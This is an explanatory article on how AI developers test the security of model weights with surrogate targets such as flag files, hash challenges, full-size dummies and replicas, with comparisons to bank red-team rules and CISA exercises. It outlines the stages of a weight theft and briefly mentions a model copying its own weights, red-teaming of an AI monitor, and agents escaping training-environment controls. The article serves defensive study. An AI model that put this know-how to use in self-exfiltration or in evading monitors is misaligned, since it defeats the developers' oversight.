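# Surrogate targets and capture-the-flag goals in tests of model weight security

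## Why do security testers not steal the real weights?

The weights of an AI model are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Companies that build the most capable models therefore keep the weights secret, and they hire red teams to attack their systems and learn whether a thief could get the weights. A red team usually goes after a surrogate target, which is anything the company tells it to reach or take instead of the weights, such as a planted file or a login on the right server. Testers call such a target a flag when capturing it counts as success. The term comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers race to find short secret strings inside computer systems.

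### What a thief would be after

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, gives the usual argument for guarding weights before anything else. A developer needs data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power to make a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its day. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip all of this and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves.

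The developer also loses control of a stolen model, because the thief can run the copy on outside machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how the company protects its Claude models, treats this as the main danger. No one can recall a stolen copy, and RAND describes the loss as irreversible. It counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two.

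The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers of closed models rarely publish either figure, so open-weight models, which anyone may download, are the best guide. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Real files are somewhat larger than this calculation suggests. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the weights of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor with the same number of parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Part of the excess is probably the scaling factors that 4-bit formats store alongside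 the weights. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so its files should be about as large if Moonshot stored them in the same way.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1 trillion parameters. At 8-bit precision it takes up 1.1 terabytes, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a firm that makes compressed versions of open models. Unsloth also offers a 223-gigabyte version that, by its own measurements, keeps 91% of the original's accuracy. A thief who could compress the weights before sending them would have about a fifth as much data to send, but would lose some quality and need to do some heavy computing inside the victim's network.

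Copies of the weights are stored in several places. The training cluster holds the current version and saves checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume after a failure. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, need the weights in memory, so a popular model exists in many copies at once. The training and inference machines together are called the production cluster. Backups contain more copies, as do the systems of cloud companies that host models for a developer. RAND points out that customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any time, which limits how far a developer can isolate these machines from the internet.

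A copy of a model's weights may also be split into pieces. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) reported that the Kimi K3 download consists of 96 files, most of them about 16 gigabytes, and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) to serve it. If the weights were spread evenly across 64 chips, each would hold about 24 gigabytes. An intruder with access to one chip's memory would get only a sixty-fourth of the model, and someone who stole all the weights would still have to rent or own hardware on that scale to run the model.

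### The steps of a theft

Anthropic describes six routes of attack and sorts them into three phases: initial compromise, the move to wider access, and the acquisition and exfiltration of the target. Exfiltration means moving data out of a system without permission. It helps to count five steps instead, because acquiring the target and exfiltrating it are rather different jobs, and the time needed to steal terabytes is a separate difficulty.

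1. Entry. The attacker gains a first foothold: an employee's laptop or phone, a software library or supplier on which the developer relies, an office, a badly configured cloud server. Anthropic's defences at this step include a list of approved programs for company devices, which stops the cruder kinds of malware from running.
2. Reaching the weights. The foothold is rarely on the right machine, so the attacker moves from system to system and gathers permissions on the way. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon lapses. One stolen account should not be enough.
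3. Reading them in usable form. An attacker on the right server may find encrypted files, or fragments spread over dozens of chips, or an interface that returns the model's answers and never its weights. RAND favours interfaces of this last kind, because most work with a model does not require free access to the numbers.
4. Carrying them out. The data must cross the boundary of the secure environment, over a network or on a physical device. Anthropic has begun to impose egress limits, caps on how much data can leave in a given time.
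5. Staying undetected long enough. This step begins at entry and ends only when the last file is out. Against it a developer has logs, automatic alerts on unusual traffic, and decoys, false assets that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

An employee with the right permissions starts at the third step, and a thief inside a cloud company may start at the second. An outsider's chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each factor is the chance of completing that step unnoticed after completing the ones before it. These four factors already account for the fifth step. This is why the choice of flag matters so much. A red team that breaks in and reaches the right server has shown that p₁ and p₂ are not small, but it has shown almost nothing about p₄. If p₄ is close to zero, the weights are fairly safe from theft over that route.

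### The tests, and who asks for them

In a penetration test, testers search a defined system for weaknesses, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and report those they manage to find and exploit in the agreed time. In a red-team exercise, the team pursues a set goal as an imagined adversary would, commonly without warning the staff who watch the alarms, so that the exercise also tests detection and response. An audit need not involve any attack. Auditors read policies, question staff and check a sample of the controls to see whether they exist and work as described. Of the three, it is mainly the red-team exercise that needs a flag, because the team must have a target to reach.

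In practice, these terms are used more loosely than defined here. Anthropic lists penetration tests and bug bounties (rewards to outsiders who report flaws) under "Audits" in its security measures. It also uses "red-teaming" for attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model, which is unrelated to theft.

A red team also needs to know which attackers to imitate. Most discussions of weight theft use the scale from RAND's study, which sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can probably stop professionals who put modest effort into any one victim, and at SL3 it can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the leading cyber powers, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are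 points on a continuum and rest on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, some of whom disagreed sharply, and averaged rough scores of which class of attacker could carry out which attack.

RAND also recommends that developers bring in outside red teams that can simulate the attackers they expect to face. Anthropic set itself a similar requirement in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which it activated in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. The standard's audit criterion calls for outside validation of the company's threat analysis, sample checks of whether controls work, and "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by expert red-teamers. The red-teamers should be well known in the industry and have earned recognition in competitive challenges, which presumably include capture-the-flag contests.

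The criterion is weaker than it may look. Anthropic must plan the tests and report the findings to its management, but the criterion sets no pass mark and does not specify what the red team should try to take. The parallel rule on misuse of the model is stricter, at least on paper, because red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently. The security standard also excludes some attackers, namely state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups of comparable ability. That puts it near SL3 but slightly below it, because Anthropic also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights.

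In the European Union, the demand comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to specifying which attackers their defences should stop. The measures for checking those defences include independent reviews and red-teaming.

### Reasons to stop short of the real thing

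Anthropic writes that outside experts carry out simulated attacks on the company, but it does not explain what these experts may take or why they would have to stop short of taking the weights. The reasons for using a surrogate are therefore largely inferred, with some support from the published rules on handling weights.

The most obvious reason is that a successful theft creates another copy to protect. Even Anthropic's lower standard, ASL-2, calls for strict control of copies and confines them to approved systems, and ASL-3 adds that as few people as possible should have access. A red team that copied the weights to its own server would put them outside all the controls under test. The developer would then have to take the team's word that it had deleted everything, and if the copy leaked from that server, the test itself would have caused the loss.

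A tester who took the real weights would also become a target. Anthropic counts suppliers among the routes by which an attacker might reach it, and a security firm holding a frontier model would be a very attractive supplier to attack, probably with a smaller security staff than the developer's. By Anthropic's definitions, anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights is also a potential "sophisticated insider", and Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 standard would stop such people. Giving a red team real weights would therefore create a kind of risk that the standard does not cover. A surrogate removes only part of this risk, because the team still knows how it reached the dummy file, and an attacker who stole its notes could follow the same route until the developer closed it.

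Both arguments are against outsiders possessing the weights, which a real transfer does not always require. The arguments are much weaker if the red team moves the weights to a sealed machine that belongs to the developer, or if the developer's own cleared staff handle the last stage.

Stealing the real weights could also disrupt service. Customers depend on the inference servers at all hours, and a bulk read of several terabytes would compete with their requests for memory and network capacity. A transfer that set off the defences might do more harm. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests exfiltration, and a block in the wrong place could cut off legitimate users. This too is inference, since Anthropic reports no such accident. A worthless file of the same size would load the network just as heavily and trip the same alarms, so the risk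 of disruption is as much a reason to avoid a full-size dummy as to avoid the weights. Citing disruption as the reason for a small flag therefore implies that nobody has tested step four at full scale on the live system.

The last reasons are contractual and legal. When a model runs on a cloud company's machines, the developer cannot authorise an attack on them alone, because the host and its other customers also have interests at stake. Anthropic requires its hosts to run penetration tests and to keep approval controls on access to models, which suggests that the hosts are responsible for arranging some of the testing. Export rules could also matter when a red team has foreign members or keeps its servers abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in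 May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. While such a rule is in force, a red team could violate it during an authorised test by copying the real weights to a server in a country the rule covers, a risk it avoids by copying a planted file of random bytes instead.

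## What can stand in for the weights, and what does capturing each stand-in prove?

A developer that will not let its red team take the weights can choose from several surrogates. They differ in how the developer confirms a capture and in how much of a theft the red team has to carry out to capture each one. Most of these differences follow from how computers store files and grant access to them, so a developer can judge a surrogate before testing with it.

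### Flag files, permissions and hashes

The simplest surrogate is a small file containing a random string, which the developer plants in the same folder or storage system as the weights. The red team captures the flag by reporting the string. A string of 32 characters drawn from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so the red team can't feasibly guess it. The developer can also make the file a decoy by attaching an alarm to it.

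A correct string shows that the team got in, reached the storage and read a file there. The team might still have been unable to read the weights, since access rules often apply to single files or folders. If an employee needs a second person's approval to open the weights, as at Anthropic, but not to open the flag file, the red team has avoided the hardest control. If the developer encrypts the weights but leaves the flag in plain text, the capture doesn't show that the team could have obtained the decryption key. The string may also have leaked from somewhere else, such as a backup or the notes of the engineer who planted it. One remedy is to put the string inside the weight file, for instance in the header that describes the file's contents, so that the same access rules and encryption protect both.

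That remedy doesn't address the later part of a theft. The string is 32 bytes, while the published files of Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes, about 49 billion times as much. A tester can copy the string from a screen by hand, without encountering any egress limit.

A red team can also stop earlier, once it can show it has permission to read the weights. It might take a screenshot of an administrator's session, or list the names and sizes of the weight files without opening any. Screenshots are easy to fake, so a careful developer would send the team an unpredictable code word and ask it to use the captured account to run a harmless command that writes the word to the server's log. The developer can then find the word in its own records, next to the account name and the time. This access test measures only access, and it carries almost no risk to the weights.

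Capturing this stand-in proves that the team got in and reached the right system, but not that it could read anything. Permissions are granted separately, so an account may be able to list files but not open them, or to restart a server but not obtain the decryption key. Administrators can often grant themselves the missing permission, and the red team may argue that it was only one command away from the weights. That is probably true, but a good monitoring system would raise an alarm at that command, and the team never ran it.

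Better evidence of reading comes from the weight file itself. The method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard algorithm computes from a piece of data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash, and there is no practical way to work out the hash of data one does not have. A test could run like this:

1. The red team announces that it can read the weights.
2. The developer picks a random position in the file and sends it to the team, together with a length (say one megabyte) and a fresh random number.
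3. The team reads that stretch of the file on the server, adds the random number to the end, and computes the hash there. It reports only the hash, which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 algorithm.
4. The developer repeats the calculation on its own copy and compares the results.

The team leaves with a hash but no weights. The position has to be random because storage systems often keep hashes of whole files to detect damage, and a team could copy one of those without opening the weights. The fresh number stops anyone from preparing answers in advance. The developer has to compute its own hash from the unencrypted weights, or a team that could read only encrypted bytes would pass.

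Repeating the challenge shows roughly how much of the file the team can read. A team that can read a fraction f of the file passes k independent challenges with probability fᵏ. If 64 chips hold equal shares of the model, an intruder who can read one chip's memory would pass a single challenge one time in 64 and two in a row one time in 4,096. Distinguishing near-complete access from complete access takes more challenges. A team that could read 90% of the file would pass ten challenges about 35% of the time, and the developer would need 44 to reduce that below 1%.

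Even those 44 challenges involve only 44 megabytes, about 0.003% of a file the size of Kimi K3's. The method therefore doesn't test whether an attacker could read the whole file, which takes longer and is more conspicuous, or transfer it out. The developer must also give outsiders access to the real weights on the understanding that only hashes will leave, and monitor their tools closely enough to enforce this.

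### Small models, full-size dummies and replicas

A developer can instead let the red team steal a real model that is no longer worth much, such as a small research model or one from several generations back. The developer can confirm the theft by comparing file hashes. A more informative check is to have the team run its copy on another machine, with the usual randomness in the model's replies switched off, and return the answers to prompts the developer chooses. Unlike a planted string or dummy file, matching answers show that the team has every piece in the right order, any keys it needed, and enough knowledge of the architecture to use the model.

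This surrogate may be less well protected than the current model because companies tend to guard valuable models more carefully. A company has less reason to demand a second approval for a model that nobody would pay for, and it may keep old models in an archive with looser rules. A capture from such an archive proves little about the current model's security. A smaller surrogate may also be easier to extract. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of Kimi K3's files, and a transfer of that size might stay well below an egress limit that would stop the larger one. Losing an old model could also do some harm, because it may reveal design choices that the company still uses. The developer can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights are already public.

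A full-size dummy tests whether the team can move a file as large as the real weights to an outside machine. The developer fills the file with random bytes, because a terabyte of zeros would compress to a tiny fraction of its size and the team could send the compressed version instead. To confirm the capture, the developer compares the hash of the file that arrived with the hash of the original.

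Random bytes are a good stand-in for stolen weights leaving the network, because a competent thief would encrypt the weights before sending them, and encrypted data look random. They are a poorer stand-in for weights still inside the network, where a thief might first have to decrypt the weights and gather the pieces from dozens of machines. A thief might also compress the weights, losing some accuracy, but random bytes can't be compressed. A full-size dummy can therefore overstate how much data a patient thief would have to move, and a developer worried about such a thief would want to try a smaller dummy as well.

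What the dummy file tests beyond data transfer depends on where the team starts. The developer can put the file behind the same controls as the weights, so that the team has to break in first. Or it can log the team into the right server and test only whether they can move a terabyte out. This pure transfer test bears directly on p₄, the chance of carrying the weights out unnoticed. The other surrogates on the live system provide little or no evidence about p₄.

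Finally, the developer can build a replica of the production environment and put the target there. The red team can then take actions that no one would permit on the production cluster, such as crashing servers or saturating the network, without harming customers. Any of the checks already described will work, and in principle the team can carry out a theft from beginning to end. However, the result applies to the real cluster only as far as the replica matches it. For example, the replica may lack the people who watch the real alarms, or the ordinary traffic in which a thief would hide a transfer.

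The table assumes that the red team starts outside the company and that the security staff do not know about the test.

| Surrogate | How the developer confirms capture | Entry | Reaching the weights | Reading them in usable form | Carrying them out | Staying undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag file beside the weights | The team reports the secret string | Yes | Yes | Only if the same rules and encryption cover both files | No | As far as one small read |
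| Proof of permission | A code word appears in the developer's log | Yes | Yes | No | No | As far as the login |
| Hash of a random part | The team's hash matches the developer's | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a small sample | No | As far as a few small reads |
| Small or obsolete model | The files match, or the copy runs | Yes | Only if the current weights share its storage and rules | Yes, under the same condition | Some gigabytes | Through a small transfer |
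| Full-size dummy | The hash matches at the receiving end | Yes | Only if it sits behind the same controls | No | Yes | Through a full-size transfer |
| Target in a replica | Any of the above | In the replica | In the replica | In the replica | In the replica | Only if someone defends the replica |

### Flags in tests of banks

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. Their testers attack the live systems that move money and need to avoid halting payments or emptying accounts.

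The most detailed rules are in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which describes red-team tests of banks, insurers, exchanges and similar firms, based on intelligence about the attackers each firm is likely to face. National authorities adopt TIBER-EU voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes much the same kind of test compulsory for the most important firms. The binding details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which mirrors TIBER-EU. The firms it covers include systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority decides that a particular firm does not warrant a test.

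A flag in these tests is usually an outcome to achieve rather than an item to find, as it would be in a hacking contest. The European Commission defines flags as key objectives that testers try to achieve in the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. The ECB gives the example of compromising a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means showing that the team could read secrets, alter data or stop a service.

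A small control team at the tested firm, whose members are almost the only staff who know about the test, sets the flags. It lists the firm's critical functions, traces each to the systems it depends on, and sets at least one flag for every system in scope. The team discusses the flags with a test manager from the supervising authority. The firm's management body approves the resulting document, and the authority validates it. An outside company then studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios. The control team selects at least three, which together must cover losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The flags may change in light of this research. After the test plan is approved, the European Commission requires both the control team's leader and the test managers to agree to any further change.

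Each flag also needs a written criterion. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) asks the firm to state what has to happen for a flag to count as reached, and gives two examples involving SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. The first is to demonstrate the ability to disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT infrastructure, and the second is to demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the accounts that receive the money. The Dutch central bank (DNB) has its own form, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), which calls the flags "crown jewels" and asks which testing activity would demonstrate the compromise of each. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), which the current guidance has replaced, used the ability to initiate an unauthorised credit transfer as its example, though it also mentioned exfiltration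 as one possible way to prove a compromise. The ECB's worked examples, old and new, concern integrity and availability, and none is a confidentiality flag, the kind closest to weight theft.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) says that testers may need to contact the control team directly and urgently, for example before they advance to a flag. The guidance allows for testers taking data out, since it asks them to explain how they will protect data during exfiltration. It also tells them to delete the firm's sensitive material from their own machines once they have delivered their final reports. The plan must divide the schedule into "in, through and out" phases, but "out" means that the testers withdraw from the firm's systems and does not require them to remove anything.

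The European Commission forbids testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, modifying information in an uncontrolled way, intentionally interrupting a critical function, going outside the agreed systems or disclosing the results without permission. Afterwards, testers must remove their backdoors and securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained. A tester who has shown how to divert a payment therefore has good reason to stop there, or to go further only in a way the control team has agreed to.

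Two other rules help ensure that a capture is meaningful. The active test lasts at least 12 weeks, and the defenders do not know about it, because they would otherwise be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as an account or a description of the network, to get them to the next stage. The ECB says that a leg-up should not give access to a flag or switch off a security control. The testers' report lists every leg-up and the flags they did and did not reach, but the test has no pass mark.

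Britain's scheme, CBEST, is older than TIBER-EU's current rules and gives the regulator more of the initiative. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* calls a flag a "compromise action". The regulator first names the important business services to test. The firm's control group then proposes the systems behind them, and the two sides agree on the compromise actions. The testers must consider all of these actions in their plan and prioritize them using intelligence on likely attackers. They test on live systems unless there are legal or ethical obstacles, and the control group can halt the test at any time if it fears damage or disruption. A typical assessment lasts 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks for planning, carrying out and reviewing the penetration test.

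The Bank of England also anticipates that a firm may try to make the test easy. Testing companies are supposed to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning its security staff or pressing for a favourable report. An AI developer that chooses its own flag faces the same temptation, and could quietly make the test easier by putting the flag file where it is easy to reach. The web edition of the guide, the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, recommends scenarios that begin with a malicious insider or a compromised supplier. These test the controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner than at the edge, and are probably a good idea for tests of weight security too.

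### CISA's tests of critical infrastructure

The rules for banks describe how tests should run, but the results normally stay confidential. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises for critical infrastructure operators that request them. It has published accounts of some exercises, without naming the operators, and these show what happens to a flag in practice.

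In advisory AA23-059A, CISA (2023) described a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large organisation with sites across the United States. The team had to gain access to two "sensitive business systems" that the organisation's trusted contacts chose, but did not have to bring anything back. CISA identifies the systems only as specialised servers called SBS 1 and SBS 2.

The team sent tailored emails to seven people, two of whom fell for them, and a later round of emails gave it a lasting foothold. It then took over a domain controller, a server that decides who may log in to what, and forged credentials that let it move between sites. It used the organisation's own software for managing employees' devices to gain full control of three workstations connected to the target systems. On an administrator's workstation, it found an open connection to a gateway machine, from which it planned to reach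 SBS 1, but it ran out of time. For SBS 2, it found likely passwords among a user's old commands, but a request for a one-time passcode stopped it.

The team captured neither flag. But nobody at the organisation noticed the team during this phase, and many exercises would have counted its control of the domain as a complete success. If the flag had been one machine closer to the entrance, the same attack would have captured it. CISA nevertheless judged that the team could have reached any machine open to the users whose workstations it controlled. That is plausible for SBS 1 but harder to accept for SBS 2, where the passcode had just stopped the team.

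In a second phase, the team stopped hiding and carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response. In one, a small transfer test, it sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine over various channels, including some that normally carry very little data, such as the internet's address look-up system. The organisation reported no reaction to the transfer. It reacted to only three of the 13 actions: it cut short a survey of its user accounts, its antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA also found that most of the servers could send traffic to the internet without restriction.

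CISA called a gigabyte "a large amount", which it is for documents and passwords, but it is roughly 1/1,560 of the size of Kimi K3's files. The team was trying to attract attention, so the lack of alarms is strong evidence that this organisation's monitoring was inadequate. It is weak evidence that 1.56 terabytes could leave unnoticed, because a transfer of that size could strain a connection or show up on a bill even if no security product was monitoring for it. The gigabyte was also mock data, and the team did not have to take it from either of the sensitive systems. The team tested access and transfer separately, never as a single theft.

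Advisory AA24-326A, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), describes a more successful attack on another critical infrastructure organisation. The team compromised the organisation's whole domain and several of the sensitive business systems it was targeting. The organisation discovered signs of the team's initial activity but did not act promptly. Here too, CISA's summary reports compromised systems but not how much data the team removed from them.

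The team entered through a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server. Another company had left it behind after an earlier authorised security assessment, and anyone who found it could have used it. This suggests that the European rules on removing backdoors serve a practical purpose, and it supports the worry that a tester's copy of real weights might remain after the test.

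### What carries over to model weights

Much of this practice would suit an AI developer. Writing down in advance what counts as a capture would prevent most disputes about flag files and administrator sessions. Agreeing the flag with someone outside the company would make it harder to choose an easy one. TIBER-EU's rule of at least one flag per system fits weights particularly well, because copies of them sit in several places and capturing a flag in one place proves nothing about the rest. The ECB also recommends that firms ensure their supplier contracts allow testing on the suppliers' systems, and a developer whose models run in someone else's data centre needs the same clause.

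Leg-ups, in which the developer gives the red team access it has not gained itself, may be the most useful practice to borrow. If a red team fails to reach the weights in 12 weeks, the developer learns something about entry but nothing about what a more patient attacker could do once inside. With a leg-up, the developer can place the team on the right server, record that it did so, and let the test continue from there. This still distorts the test, because a team that is given access produces none of the detectable activity an intruder would have produced in getting it, so the defenders have fewer chances to notice.

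The practice of pausing before capturing a flag also applies here. When the team reports that it is about to open the weight files, the developer can send it a random position for the hash test or point it to a dummy, so the real weights never have to leave.

The assumption that being able to act is nearly the same as acting often holds at a bank, but it does not carry over to model weights. A payment instruction is a short message, so a tester who stops just before sending an unauthorised one has skipped very little. The bank can also let the tester make a small transfer. One euro passes through many of the same systems and checks as a million, although banks do set limits by amount. By contrast, a tester who stops once they can read the weights has skipped the transfer of terabytes. Transferring a small amount of data instead is a poor substitute, because egress limits restrict volume.

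Theft of a bank's customer records is a closer parallel, but ten million records of one kilobyte each come to only 10 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3's files. A thief who stole half the records would still have five million to sell, while half of a model's weights would be close to worthless.

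## What have AI developers disclosed about such tests?

CISA reported what its red team had to reach, where the team got stuck and how much mock data it sent out. No AI developer appears to have published as much about a test attack on its own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both say outside experts attack their systems, and OpenAI names the firm it hired. But neither company has said in its main accounts of these tests what the attackers had to capture.

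### Anthropic

Anthropic gave its fullest description of its simulated attacks in its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections. It wrote that the attackers probe its infrastructure and products for weaknesses that could expose the weights. It did not name the attackers or disclose what they had to capture, how long they had, how far they got, whether the security staff noticed them or whether any of them tried a bulk transfer.

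Anthropic said that outside auditors of its first ASL-3 design had made important suggestions, but did not say what they were. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks, so some accounts or systems were presumably exempt from some controls at the time. Such exemptions affect the choice of flag, because a red team's failure to capture a flag on a fully protected system is no evidence that a copy of the weights on an exempt system is secure.

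In the same document, Anthropic was more open about tests of whether people could misuse its models. It said that HackerOne helped run its bug bounty for such misuse, and it named the model that testers attacked. It also reported that testers found a few potentially effective methods and that it found ways to counter them. Anthropic listed a bug bounty under weight security too, but gave no findings from it.

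Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has an appendix on weight security that lists ten controls and reports no test of any of them. The controls include egress limits, two-party approval, a requirement that privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and a rule that stops anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from an unapproved network, even if the request carries valid credentials.

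Eight of the ten controls make it harder to get in, reach the weights or escape notice. The other two, the egress limits and the storage rule, mainly make it harder to take the weights out. A red team sent to capture a small flag file could therefore encounter the first eight but not these two. The hourly login would also hinder the team less than it would hinder a thief who needed many hours to transfer the weights.

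Anthropic still treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers that specifically target it as out of scope, but its stated reason has changed. In 2025 it expected further testing to confirm that its model would not much increase the ability of state programmes to do harm. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against such attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. If a red team imitates only the attackers in scope, its failure may provide little evidence about a state's chances of success.

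The 2025 standard's requirement to use outside red-teamers may have lapsed as well. The February report applies a newer version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to every model. Anthropic says it found the earlier lists of required controls too rigid and has dropped parts of them. Its new summary of ASL-3 keeps the aim of protecting weights against most attackers and the list of excluded attackers. It omits the criterion on audits and red-teaming, though the company may well continue the tests.

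Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, and some material on two-party approval from the public version of the February report for reasons of public safety. Its second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's own models. A model that tried to copy its own weights would start inside the network, much as an employee would, so a test that starts outside the network provides little evidence about this risk.

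*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reviews Anthropic's 186-page August report. According to the post, Anthropic again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six, without indicating which, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to copy a model's abilities, and expects attackers to improve faster than defences. If that is right, a year-old test result is a poor guide to current security. The post mentions no red-team result for the weights.

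There is a good argument for this secrecy. A red team's report on the weights is close to a plan for stealing them, and a leading AI developer can't publish one anonymously, as CISA's clients could. Even admitting that nobody had tested a bulk transfer might encourage a thief to try one. But Anthropic publishes results for other defences. In February it reported a pilot evaluation of an AI monitor that looks for harmful actions by its coding agents. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, and 98% and 100% of two smaller sets. According to a secondhand account on ai.rud.is, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similarly brief disclosure about a test of weight security could give the kind of flag, the time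 allowed and the furthest step reached, and would probably help a thief very little.

Anthropic has also disclosed more about a real intrusion than about its tests. In April 2026, according to the same blog, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models. They could use one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the intrusion, and reported that nobody had accessed weights. The case is some evidence of how long an intrusion through a supplier can go unnoticed, but not of how later steps in an attack would go, because the key only let its holders use the models.

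### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) states that SpecterOps, a security firm, runs continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments to find weaknesses and improve detection and response. The inclusion of production suggests that SpecterOps attacks the live systems, where copies of the weights would be, and not only a replica. But OpenAI does not mention weights, specify a flag, report any results, or say whether SpecterOps tried to extract a large volume of data.

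SpecterOps (2026) lists OpenAI among the organisations whose red teams and defenders it has worked with. The firm makes BloodHound, software that helps defenders find and close the paths an attacker could follow to critical systems. That expertise is more relevant to reaching the weights, the second step of a theft, than to getting them out, the fourth. If SpecterOps has tested weight security at OpenAI, it has probably produced more evidence about p₂ than about p₄. This is a guess based on the firm's speciality, and OpenAI could have asked for something else.

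OpenAI also pays outsiders who report flaws. It raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reported another increase in November 2026. Bounties work best for finding single flaws. Researchers who find one are usually expected to report it and stop, so their reports rarely show whether an attacker could combine several flaws to reach the weights.

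More recently, OpenAI has used its own models to search for flaws. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide sprint of more than 250 people that covered more than 100 service areas. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents tried to reproduce suspected flaws in isolated environments and succeeded with 19.5% of them. The exercise had no flag, because success meant confirming a flaw and fixing it. OpenAI does not mention theft of its weights here either. Fixing flaws makes theft harder but doesn't show how far an attacker could get with those that remain.

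On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. The stated aim, to find weaknesses and help protect OpenAI's platforms, was again much broader than preventing weight theft.

The closest thing to a published capture-the-flag goal comes from a test with a different purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack the barriers around the systems where it trains and evaluates new models. The attacking agents had to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and set up unauthorised communication between isolated environments, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026). Someone stealing weights from those systems over a network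 would also need a way out, so the test is somewhat relevant to weight security. But the agents only had to make a connection, whereas a thief would also have to move terabytes of data through it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

There appears to be no public account of a commissioned attack on weight security at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft. These companies may still run such tests. Google and Microsoft have employed red teams for many years, and their targets may well include model weights. Meta and xAI have released the weights of some models, so those weights don't need protection from theft, but they keep others private.

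The lack of information about Google and Microsoft matters beyond their own models, because both companies also host Claude.

### The dispute over cloud partners

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic says it offers Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, among other places. Copies of the weights are therefore presumably in all three companies' data centres, on machines that Anthropic does not physically control.

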